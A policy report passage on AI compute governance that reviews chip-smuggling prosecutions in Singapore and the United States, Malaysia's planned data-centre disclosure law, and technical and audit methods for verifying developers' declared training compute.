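In the Singapore case, local companies bought servers from American and Taiwanese suppliers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three senior officers of the Aperia group of companies told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the group's companies would be the end user. Prosecutors say this was false. They also charged the controller of a separate company, who allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them to others. This would have been plausible, because a cloud provider is a legitimate end user and needs many servers.

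The police learned of the case from an anonymous tip-off. In Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister said the tip had not come from any government and the United States had made no request. However, The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* traces the case to an American inquiry into DeepSeek. Police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged the first three men the next day. Investigators could follow the servers to Malaysia, but the minister said Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders", so he asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

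No court appears to have reached a verdict in the case, 21 months after the first charges. In June 2025 a court adjourned it because the police needed more time to review documents and get responses from abroad, according to Yong's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*. Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer in April 2026, four companies in July and a fifth person in November. The November charges concern 917 servers worth more than $100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Aperia's former chief executive and the group's three companies are contesting all the charges.

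The main charge in Singapore is fraud on the supplier, which carries up to 20 years in prison and does not require a law about AI chips. A compute law could similarly make it an offence for a developer to lie to its cloud provider about a training run. A provider that unknowingly repeated the lie in its own report would not be the right party to punish.

### Two American cases

The largest American case concerns about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises a March 2026 indictment against a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers in 2024 and 2025, and that large quantities then went to China. The defendants and the buying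 company's executives allegedly prepared false records naming that company as the end user, so that the server maker would approve the sales.

If that is true, people at the seller helped write the false statement that its compliance staff relied on. Heim and colleagues raised a similar concern about cloud providers that invest in their customers.

Two inspections did not immediately stop the scheme. The manufacturer audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected it that December. Prosecutors say the conspirators had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas because the real servers had already gone to China. A count of the boxes would have matched the paperwork, but switching on a few machines chosen at random would probably have exposed the replicas.

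The Justice Department credited an FBI investigation in its announcement but did not explain how the investigation started. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remain allegations, and the manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro, is not a defendant.

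In the second case, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and then had the servers sent on to China. The packing list for one order of 27 servers with H100 chips showed a shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that the servers did go there, and that an alleged accomplice soon afterwards emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had been shipped to China. By that account, the packing list was accurate but covered only the first part of the journey.

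| Case | Statement alleged to be false | From first alleged offence to first charges | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia | A company in the group would use the servers | 15 months | Charges pending |
| $2.5 billion of servers | The Southeast Asian buyer would use them | About 29 months | One guilty plea, other charges pending |
| Earthmade | Users were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore | At least 33 months | Charges pending |

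These delays are long enough that a developer that made a false declaration could train several models, each taking 90 days, before facing a charge. The authority would need a way to act while a case was open, such as suspending a model's release if its developer refuses to document the compute total.

A high maximum penalty doesn't guarantee a long sentence either. Conspiracy to violate US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a defendant in another chip case to one year and one day, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

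### How many chips are smuggled

Prosecutions show that false statements occur, but not how common they are. By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling. Nobody knows how many smugglers went undetected, for the same reason that Fisman and Wei could not use customs forms to count undetected liars.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. On these estimates, smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

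The estimate comes from a model of two smuggling routes. The model splits each route into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sells in a year, and uses plausible values taken from press investigations. It then weights the two routes by probability. The result is an extrapolation from known cases, most of which are based on what smugglers and buyers told journalists.

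A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives roughly 98,000 chips. But some listings were probably fake, and large deals are unlikely to appear on such sites, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

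Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue, also cited as a sign of smuggling, is weaker evidence. It was 18% in 2024, far more than Singapore's own AI companies seemed to need. But Yong reports that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue, and that customers centralise invoicing there for sales to other countries. Most of the gap may therefore be ordinary accounting.

The public figures since then mostly concern single cases, but they suggest that the bottom of the CNAS range is too low. Earthmade's 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 H100s. Prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. That would be about 14,500 chips, or fewer if the servers held newer, more expensive models. If the allegation is true, one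 group moved roughly 10,000 chips within a few weeks. However, those shipments took place in 2025, and the CNAS estimate is for 2024.

### Six officers for most of Asia

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people who can visit a buyer and look for the chips. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025. One of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, with duties that included investigations, inspections and meetings with companies. The Bureau also cannot freely investigate inside China.

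In 2024 the Bureau had $55 million to enforce all export controls. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from just three reported smuggling cases that year were larger. They recommend a bigger budget, a duty to notify the Bureau whenever restricted chips are exported or change owner, and rewards for whistleblowers. Suppliers must now file monthly reports for some shipments to five countries, which is a limited version of the proposed notification duty. The Singapore case supports rewarding whistleblowers, since it began with an anonymous message and has so far led to charges against five people.

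A compute authority would have far fewer companies to watch, whereas smugglers can set up a new company within days for a few thousand dollars. But if the authority checked declarations against the number of chips at a site, it would depend on the same kind of visit and need inspectors who can tell a working server from an empty case.

### Megaspeed

The best-known investigation, into the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, which bought Nvidia chips, has not produced any charges. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) publicly described the inquiry, which agencies rarely do while a case is open. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the dates. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia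 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so the company needs a licence to obtain US exports and will probably not get one. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the listing followed criticism from lawmakers and the Treasury Secretary, after news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive drew attention to the case. The department also listed six others, including Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and a unit of the Chinese company Alibaba. Megaspeed says it complies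 with US export controls, and Alibaba denies diverting restricted chips.

Nobody has publicly established that Megaspeed made a false statement. The Bureau justified the listings by a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips, as quoted in Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and it lets the Bureau stop further deliveries during an investigation. Even so, the listing came 17 months after the visit. Nvidia, which had sold Megaspeed the chips, could act much sooner because a company can refuse a customer without proving anything.

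### Malaysia's plan

In several of these cases, the chips were routed through Malaysia. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a new law would make data centres disclose how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI) they import and how much electricity they use. He acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, operators would also have to disclose their facilities' locations and their largest customers. The government wants to track data centres throughout their life, not only when it approves them.

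The duty would be one of the first to require data centres to declare AI hardware to their host country. It would cover only GPUs under US export controls, as Johari explained in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. That scope suits the immediate purpose of reassuring Washington, but the declarations would not measure all computing capacity because they would omit clusters of Chinese-made chips.

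The bill should reach parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. In late November the trade ministry still had no details of data centres' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in the article said that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that those that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the machines. He suggested a secure and confidential reporting channel. A law could also override the confidentiality agreements, but it could not make operators disclose information they don't have, so the duty to report customers should extend to the companies that rent space from them.

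On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, in The Straits Times, reports that he has asked the United States for a list of the importers. Since July 2025 (The Straits Times gives July 2026), Malaysia has required a permit for powerful American AI chips, but only to export, transit or transship them. Smugglers don't apply for permits, so without a record of imports, officials can't tell that a batch of chips has gone missing.

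Malaysia could check operators' declarations against an American list, much as Fisman and Wei used Hong Kong's export data, but only if the list showed where each server was delivered. A list of Nvidia's direct customers would name server makers and companies that pay from Singapore, and could miss most of the Malaysian sites where the chips were installed.

### What an electricity meter can show

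Electricity use would be hard to interpret as a check on the number of GPUs in a data centre, even though a server stops drawing power once it leaves the building. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reports that Malaysia's data centres used 603 megawatts (MW) in June 2025, or 47% of the 1,276 MW they had declared as their maximum demand. The country's Energy Commission suspected that some applications for power were speculative.

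The shortfall was 673 MW, enough to run about 480,000 H100s if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Operators reserved more electricity than they needed, or more than they needed yet, and many of these sites do ordinary computing, so nobody suggests that this many chips are missing. But if half of the declared demand goes unused even at honest data centres, low consumption at one site is no reason for suspicion. The government plans to charge operators for electricity they reserve and do not use, which should make their declarations more accurate. Until then, officials should compare a site's metered consumption with the number of chips it declares, not with the power it reserved.

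That comparison depends on the type of chip. Tom's Hardware lists the H100's rated power as 700 watts and the newer B200's as 1,000. The table is based on the assumption that a data centre draws twice its chips' rated power, to allow for cooling, networks and the rest of each server. It uses a speed of 36,000 TPP for the B200, consistent with the earlier figure of 334 chips for the American threshold.

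| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total draw per chip | 1.4 kilowatts | 2 kilowatts |
| Chips that 14 MW can run | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Combined speed | 158 million TPP | 252 million TPP |
| Time to train with 10^26 FLOP (16-bit, 40% utilisation) | 292 days | 184 days |

A meter reading of 14 MW could therefore come from either of two clusters whose computing speeds differ by a factor of about 1.6. The estimated number of chips also depends on the assumed overhead. If the site drew only 1.6 times the chips' rated power, 14 MW would run 12,500 H100s. Tom's Hardware adds that chips may not draw their rated power in real work, and that imported chips may go uninstalled for a long time.

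Power readings can still expose a large discrepancy. If an operator declared 10,000 H100s but had sent 8,000 of them abroad, the site would draw about 2.8 MW when busy, a fifth of the expected amount. If only 1,000 chips were missing, the reading would fall by a tenth, which idle machines could explain equally well. Officials can also use the meter to estimate the most computing a site could be doing, if they assume it has the most efficient chips it could have. For example, a site that never draws more than 1 MW is not training one of the largest models.

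The planned law would cover only GPUs under American export controls, which would weaken even this check. The meter records the power used by every machine in the building, so an operator that no longer had its restricted chips could say that other chips, which it does not have to declare, were using the power. Requiring a count of all AI chips would close that gap. Johari has not said whether operators will have to give chip models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect the sites. Knowing the chip models would remove most of the uncertainty about speed. Serial numbers would let an inspector compare a few machines with the supplier's delivery records, or use the location checks that some newer chips support.

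## How a compute declaration could be checked

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify the compute figures that companies report. The fullest plan for doing so is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND. They wrote it for agreements between rival states, in which a government might help its own companies lie. A national authority checking a private developer may not need the plan's most elaborate parts, because it can demand documents and enter premises.

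### Four questions for an inspector

Once organisations have declared their large clusters and how they use them, an inspector has four questions to answer.

| Question | Concerns | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Declared uses | A run declared at 6 × 10^25 FLOP took 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Was the declared work permitted? | Declared uses | The total is correct, but the developer skipped the tests the law requires |
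| Did the declared cluster do anything else? | Undeclared uses | The cluster also trained a second model |
| Are there other clusters? | Undeclared uses | The developer trained a model in a data centre it never declared |

By recalculating the declared total, the authority answers only the first question. A company that wants to cheat will look for the question the authority checks least well, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check will succeed. The company could also combine small omissions, taking some chip time from a declared cluster and some from a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each kind of omission at half the amount that matters overall.

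The plan covers only large-scale work, defined as work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Chips in many locations count as one cluster if a single organisation controls them.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers of similar methods. Each layer could in principle be used on its own to answer all four questions, so a company would have to defeat every layer to be safe from detection.

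The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could record the chip's jobs and sign the record with a key that the owner cannot read. The signed record could confirm that a certain model came from certain code and data. This layer gives the most direct view of the work, but it relies on hardware that the declarant owns and keeps in its own building. Security features in high-performance chips have a mixed record, and the maker often can't repair a hardware flaw after the sale. Replacing the chips instead would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each.

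Two layers avoid this problem by using separate devices. Network taps record a sample of the data that chips exchange, which an inspector can compare with the traffic that the declared job should produce. Sensors measure physical signs such as power draw, which show how hard the chips worked but reveal less about what the work was for. The authority would therefore also have to re-run parts of the declared work on machines it trusts. Both kinds of device could be fitted to existing chips, although the most thorough taps would require changes to the hardware around the chips. Precise measurement might take one sensor per chip, while one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

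The remaining three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Many people work on large models. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. The authority could require all relevant employees to visit its office from time to time, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Employees could then compare the declaration with what they know. For example, an engineer who had worked on a run for 90 days would notice if the company had declared only 45 days.

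Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and they may expose attempts to tamper with the technical checks. They work less well if only a few loyal employees know about the violation, and there would be fewer possible witnesses if AI systems took over engineering work. Intelligence agencies are better suited to finding hidden clusters abroad than to routine enforcement against a domestic company.

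The paper is based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed. It predicts that companies could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. Until then, a compute law would have to rely mainly on people and records.

### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, describes an earlier five-step scheme. It relies on the fact that a model's weights are the result of everything that happened in training.

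1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, where the owner can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps the copy, along with a training record that contains the settings, the data in order and full copies of the model at intervals.
3. An inspector selects chips at random from a directory of owners, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
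4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the training record that led to them.
5. The inspector picks a few segments between two saved copies of the model, re-runs the training for those segments and compares the result with the later copy.

An inspector can re-run a few segments of the training and compare the results with the record, which takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. The comparison allows for small differences, because the same training steps do not give exactly the same result each time on real hardware. If the results match closely enough, the inspector can calculate the compute from the size of the model and the amount of data.

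The inspector also needs to see only some of the chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a year on an undeclared run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the EU threshold. Shavit rounds the H100's 16-bit speed to 10^15 FLOP per second and assumes full utilisation, so the run needs 314 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one in the past 30 days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence is therefore:

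314 ÷ 100,000 × 95% ≈ 0.3%

For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the number of inspections n must satisfy:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^n = 0.9

This gives about 770 inspections a year. A larger run uses more chips and is easier to find, so about 60 inspections would be enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If that run could be anywhere among ten million chips worldwide, about 6,000 inspections would be needed.

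These figures apply to runs that continue to at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from before a run reaches the threshold proves nothing. An authority that wanted to catch runs at 10^25 FLOP would have to plan its sample for runs half that size and inspect about twice as many chips.

Shavit estimated that monitoring runs of around 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year. That is a modest number for a treaty organisation (the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021), but far more than the six officers the Bureau of Industry and Security had for most of Asia.

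The scheme depends on the directory being complete. Starting one at the factories is fairly easy, because fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. Keeping it accurate after chips are resold is harder, as the smuggling cases show, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. No one had proved that a developer could not fabricate a convincing training record. Researchers had already fooled some early versions of the re-running test, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future work.

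### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: "currently deployable" (working systems or prototypes exist), "near-term" (engineers could build the mechanism without basic research), "requires R&D" (the idea is plausible but has no working prototype) and "speculative" (there is no clear way to build it). Ansari rates eight as currently deployable, at least in a limited form, but several of these, such as export controls, restrict access to chips and do not check how anyone uses them.

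The table combines his ratings with methods that he does not rate separately.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | How many chip-hours a customer rented | Usable now |
| Chip purchase records | How many chips a company acquired | Usable now for known sales; a full registry is near-term |
| Scheduler logs | Which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long | Usable now, but the cluster's operator keeps them |
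| Site visits | Whether the declared chips are present and working | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Runs or clusters missing from the declaration | Usable now |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Signed measurements from chips | How much work a chip did | Near-term with existing features; secure versions require R&D |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | Requires R&D |
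| Cryptographic proof of training | That a particular run produced a particular model | Requires R&D, including better methods |

The methods usable now are most convincing when combined. Scheduler logs, which come from the software that assigns jobs to chips, give the most detail, but a developer with its own cluster could edit them. An authority could compare the logs with the chip seller's delivery records, electricity meter readings and what the engineers remember. Financial audits would also help, because a company that hides a cluster also has to hide what it paid for the chips, the building and the power.

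A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the approach as highly feasible within two to four years, but notes that it is not very precise. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips. A location check can show that chips have left a declared cluster, but not what they computed there.

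Signed measurements would be more useful for a compute total. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help programmers find faults, not to provide evidence against the chip's owner. Confidential computing could provide signed statements, but when Ansari reviewed the feature in April 2026, it did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, so it could not cover large training runs. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If manufacturers started now, an authority could rely on secure metering between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

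Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks, but offers only a schematic design.

Cryptographic proofs would let a developer show that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data. They would be the strongest evidence, but *OVIG* (2026) reports that current systems are still demanding and hard to use for large models. It proposes a less demanding check that re-examines selected parts of a training run. *AIBoMGen* (2026) demonstrates a simpler approach, in which the training platform signs a record of the model, data and settings, and anyone can later check whether the files have changed. The prototype handles only models for images and tables of data. It also requires developers to train on a platform that produces the record,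 and a developer that wanted to hide information would avoid such a platform.

### Experiments with sensors

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that sensors could help detect undeclared training on a declared cluster. In the first, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He gave his software examples of only permitted work, which were an idle chip and a model answering prompts, and the software flagged anything that looked different.

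The method Kimpson tested flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson cites two earlier studies from 2026 whose software recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy. That software had learned from labelled examples of training, and it did much worse against some disguises that were not in those examples.

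The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about one three-thousandth the size of the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. At the same false alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An authority could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. The method also requires the permitted work to be recorded completely and honestly, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. Kimpson did not test the method against an operator who adapts to the detector.

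*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of a whole data centre. A training run repeats the same steps, so its power draw has a rhythm. Using a meter that took at least two readings a second, the paper's method detected at least 96% of runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective of the eight ways tested to hide a run, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding a run this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

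The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total electricity use that Malaysia plans to collect, because it gives some indication of the type of work. But the results need to be confirmed at a real data centre, where other equipment also draws power. Neither method measures how many FLOP a run took, so an authority would use them to find undeclared training, then use other records to calculate its size.

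### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the work that a cluster could have done with the work its owner has declared. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and reports on a period of 90 days. If every chip trained models at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform:

100,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 40% × 90 days ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The same period contains 216 million chip-hours. The company might account for them as follows.

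| Declared use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 86.4 million | 40% |
| Answering users' questions | 64.8 million | 30% |
| Experiments and synthetic data | 21.6 million | 10% |
| Idle or under repair | 10.8 million | 5% |
| Unexplained | 32.4 million | 15% |

On a cluster of this size, an unexplained 15% of compute is enough for a training run of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A gap of about 3% would be enough to reach that threshold. The possible run is larger if the authority assumes 8-bit numbers and 60% utilisation.

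| Unexplained share | Possible run at 16-bit, 40% | Possible run at 8-bit, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3% | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5% | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 15% | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

On the less favourable assumptions, the authority would have to explain about 99% of the chip-hours to rule out a run at the EU threshold, and about 89% to rule out one at the American threshold. Because the thresholds are fixed, they become harder to police as clusters grow, since the authority must explain a larger share of the chip-hours. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, an unexplained 15% could provide at most 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

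A discrepancy justifies asking questions but does not prove a hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that an authority should first ask for clarification, then investigate the discrepancy, and only later impose closer monitoring or partial penalties.

The authority can't accept the chip-hours a company declares for each job without checking them, because the company could hide a second run by overstating how long the first one took. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check the declared figures.

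One method is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared job should have needed if the company had worked efficiently. Suppose the authority confirms that the model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but assumes 50% utilisation. It would then allow only 69.1 million chip-hours for the run. An honest company that achieved 40% utilisation would have to explain another 17.3 million, or 8% of the cluster's total. That is more than the 3% gap in which a run at the EU threshold could fit.

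Another way to check a declaration is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw. This avoids guessing the utilisation, but the power needed for each operation depends on the type of job, the temperature and the condition of the hardware. The authority would also have to allow for recomputation, which the EU guidelines let developers leave out of the total.

The authority could also learn what sensor readings each declared job produces and count the hours with matching readings. Kimpson's experiment is an early test of this method. The method seems the most promising of the three for closing small gaps, because it does not require an exact count of operations, but it needs many more sensors than data centres have today.

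For the next few years, an authority would probably have to combine scheduler logs with spot checks. It could choose a few hundred hours at random, ask the company what particular chips were doing then, and request the saved model or output from each job. This would not account for every chip-hour, but a company hiding a run would risk being asked about it in every spot check.

### Running models and generating data

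Work other than training is harder to account for. According to Baker and colleagues, the utilisation of an AI chip can range from less than 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Answering users often leaves much of a chip's speed unused, so it is hard to estimate the chip-hours required from the number of questions answered.

Suppose the company in the example used its 500-billion-parameter model to process 23 trillion tokens for users. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That would need about 65 million chip-hours at 10% utilisation, or half as many at 20%, a difference equal to 15% of the cluster's total. An inspector could narrow this range by timing the service on a sample of the company's machines. The billing system would show how many tokens outside customers had paid for.

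Synthetic data adds a classification problem, because generating it looks much like answering users, but the EU counts that compute if the text stays private. The training record would show how much synthetic text went into the new model, but not how much was generated and discarded. Generating 2 trillion tokens with the 500-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer generated five times as much and kept only the best fifth, the total would be 10^25 FLOP, enough to reach the EU threshold before counting any training.

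Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to generate text that is later discarded also counts. A record of the model's training data would not include that text, so an authority would need the logs of the generating model as well. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for the program that produced the data, which an inspector could run on a small sample to see what share of the text the developer normally discards.

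Data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as weather simulations. An inspector can re-run parts of these jobs in much the same way, or ask whether the jobs make sense for the business. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations, which would be suspicious.

### Training at several sites

When a developer splits a training run between sites, as in the earlier example of two cloud providers, the authority has to add up the declarations. The copies of the model in the training record would help it notice the split. If the first copy from one site isn't a random starting point, the model had already been trained elsewhere, and the developer should be able to say where.

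Training spread across many sites is harder to check, because much of it could take place on clusters too small to declare. Ansari cites research in which start-ups trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The research leaves it unclear whether this approach can keep up with the largest models. Ansari warns that if it keeps improving, large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

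Checks on people and chip ownership would depend less on where the chips are than checks on buildings would. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 23 million H100-hours in any location, and someone has to buy or rent the chips.

### Keeping trade secrets

Under the plan by Baker and colleagues, developers would have to declare their total compute and also make their weights, training data and code available for checking. The weights, data and code are among the most valuable things developers own, so they would reasonably refuse to hand them to a foreign inspector and might hesitate to give them to their own government.

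One solution is a trusted cluster, a small computing centre that both sides secure. The authority knows that the tests are genuine because it supplies the machines, and the developer can stop the inspector from taking the model away because it controls what leaves the room. The developer brings in large files, but the cluster releases only a short answer, such as whether the re-run segment matched. In Shavit's version, the developer first gives the authority only hashes of its training record. It later brings the record itself to the cluster, where comparing it with the hashes shows whether the developer has changed it.

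Confidential computing could do the same on ordinary AI chips, if their security is good enough. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, the UK's AI Security Institute used it to run safety tests without exposing the confidential material. The tests covered what a model can do, not how much compute it took to train, but a compute check needs the same protection.

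The developer also has to decide how open-ended the tests can be. A fixed program reveals the least information, but it may miss an unexpected trick. Human auditors can follow up on something odd, but they remember what they have seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually offer both advantages, because an operator could erase their memory after the inspection.

Checking only the compute total can be much less intrusive. An auditor needs the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the chip logs, and can examine them at the developer's office. The auditor need only report whether the declared total is within the permitted margin. The authority would ask to re-run part of the training only if the figures were inconsistent with each other or with another source.

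## The design choices compared, and how often checks must happen

An auditor with the right logs could probably check a compute total within days. How often an authority should send an auditor depends on what a developer gains by lying, what it would lose if caught, and who else could contradict its declaration. The rules for wood, chemicals, carbon and compute differ on all three, and the table shows them as of December 2026.

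| Regime | Declarant | Trigger | Content | Who else has evidence | Checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wood imports | Importer | Any covered plant product | Species, country of harvest, value, quantity | Foreign supplier; the wood itself | Rare | $250, up to prison for a knowing falsehood |
| US chemical imports | Importer | Each shipment | Certificate of compliance or exemption | Foreign supplier | Rare | Detention of goods; perjury |
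| EU carbon border rules | Importer | 50 tonnes of goods a year | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Foreign plant, verifier | Yearly, for actual values | About €100 per missing tonne |
| US rule for developers (never in force) | Developer or cluster owner | 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | Planned runs, security, test results | Cloud provider | No routine check | $10,000 or a year in prison, or both |
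| US cloud proposal (not in force) | Cloud provider | Foreign customer's large training run | Customer's identity, estimated compute | Customer | Possible yearly review of identity checks | $250,000 or twice the transaction |
| EU AI Act | Developer | 10^25 FLOP | Estimated compute | Cloud provider | On request | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California and New York | Developer | 10^26 operations | Safety documents, no compute total | Cloud provider | No routine check of compute | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York |
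| US remote-access rule | Chip seller or data centre | 12 million TPP for restricted customers | Licence application; capacity records on file | Customers, chip suppliers | By the seller, before a sale | Loss of chip supplies; export penalties |
| Malaysia's planned law | Data centre | Restricted GPUs | Chip imports, electricity use, largest customers | Chip supplier, electricity company | Undecided | Undecided |

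In every row, someone other than the declarant has useful evidence. Only the carbon rules routinely require an independent third party to confirm the figure, and only if the importer wants to use the plant's actual emissions. Under the EU and state AI laws, officials see the cloud provider's invoices only if they ask for them.

### When a false declaration pays

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. As Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the other things they could do with their time and money. For a false declaration, this comes down to a simple condition. Lying pays if

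gain > chance of punishment × penalty

If the chance of punishment is 1%, a fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $10,000. If the fine is instead 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $50 billion would face a fine of $1.5 billion, which has an expected cost of $15 million at the same chance of punishment.

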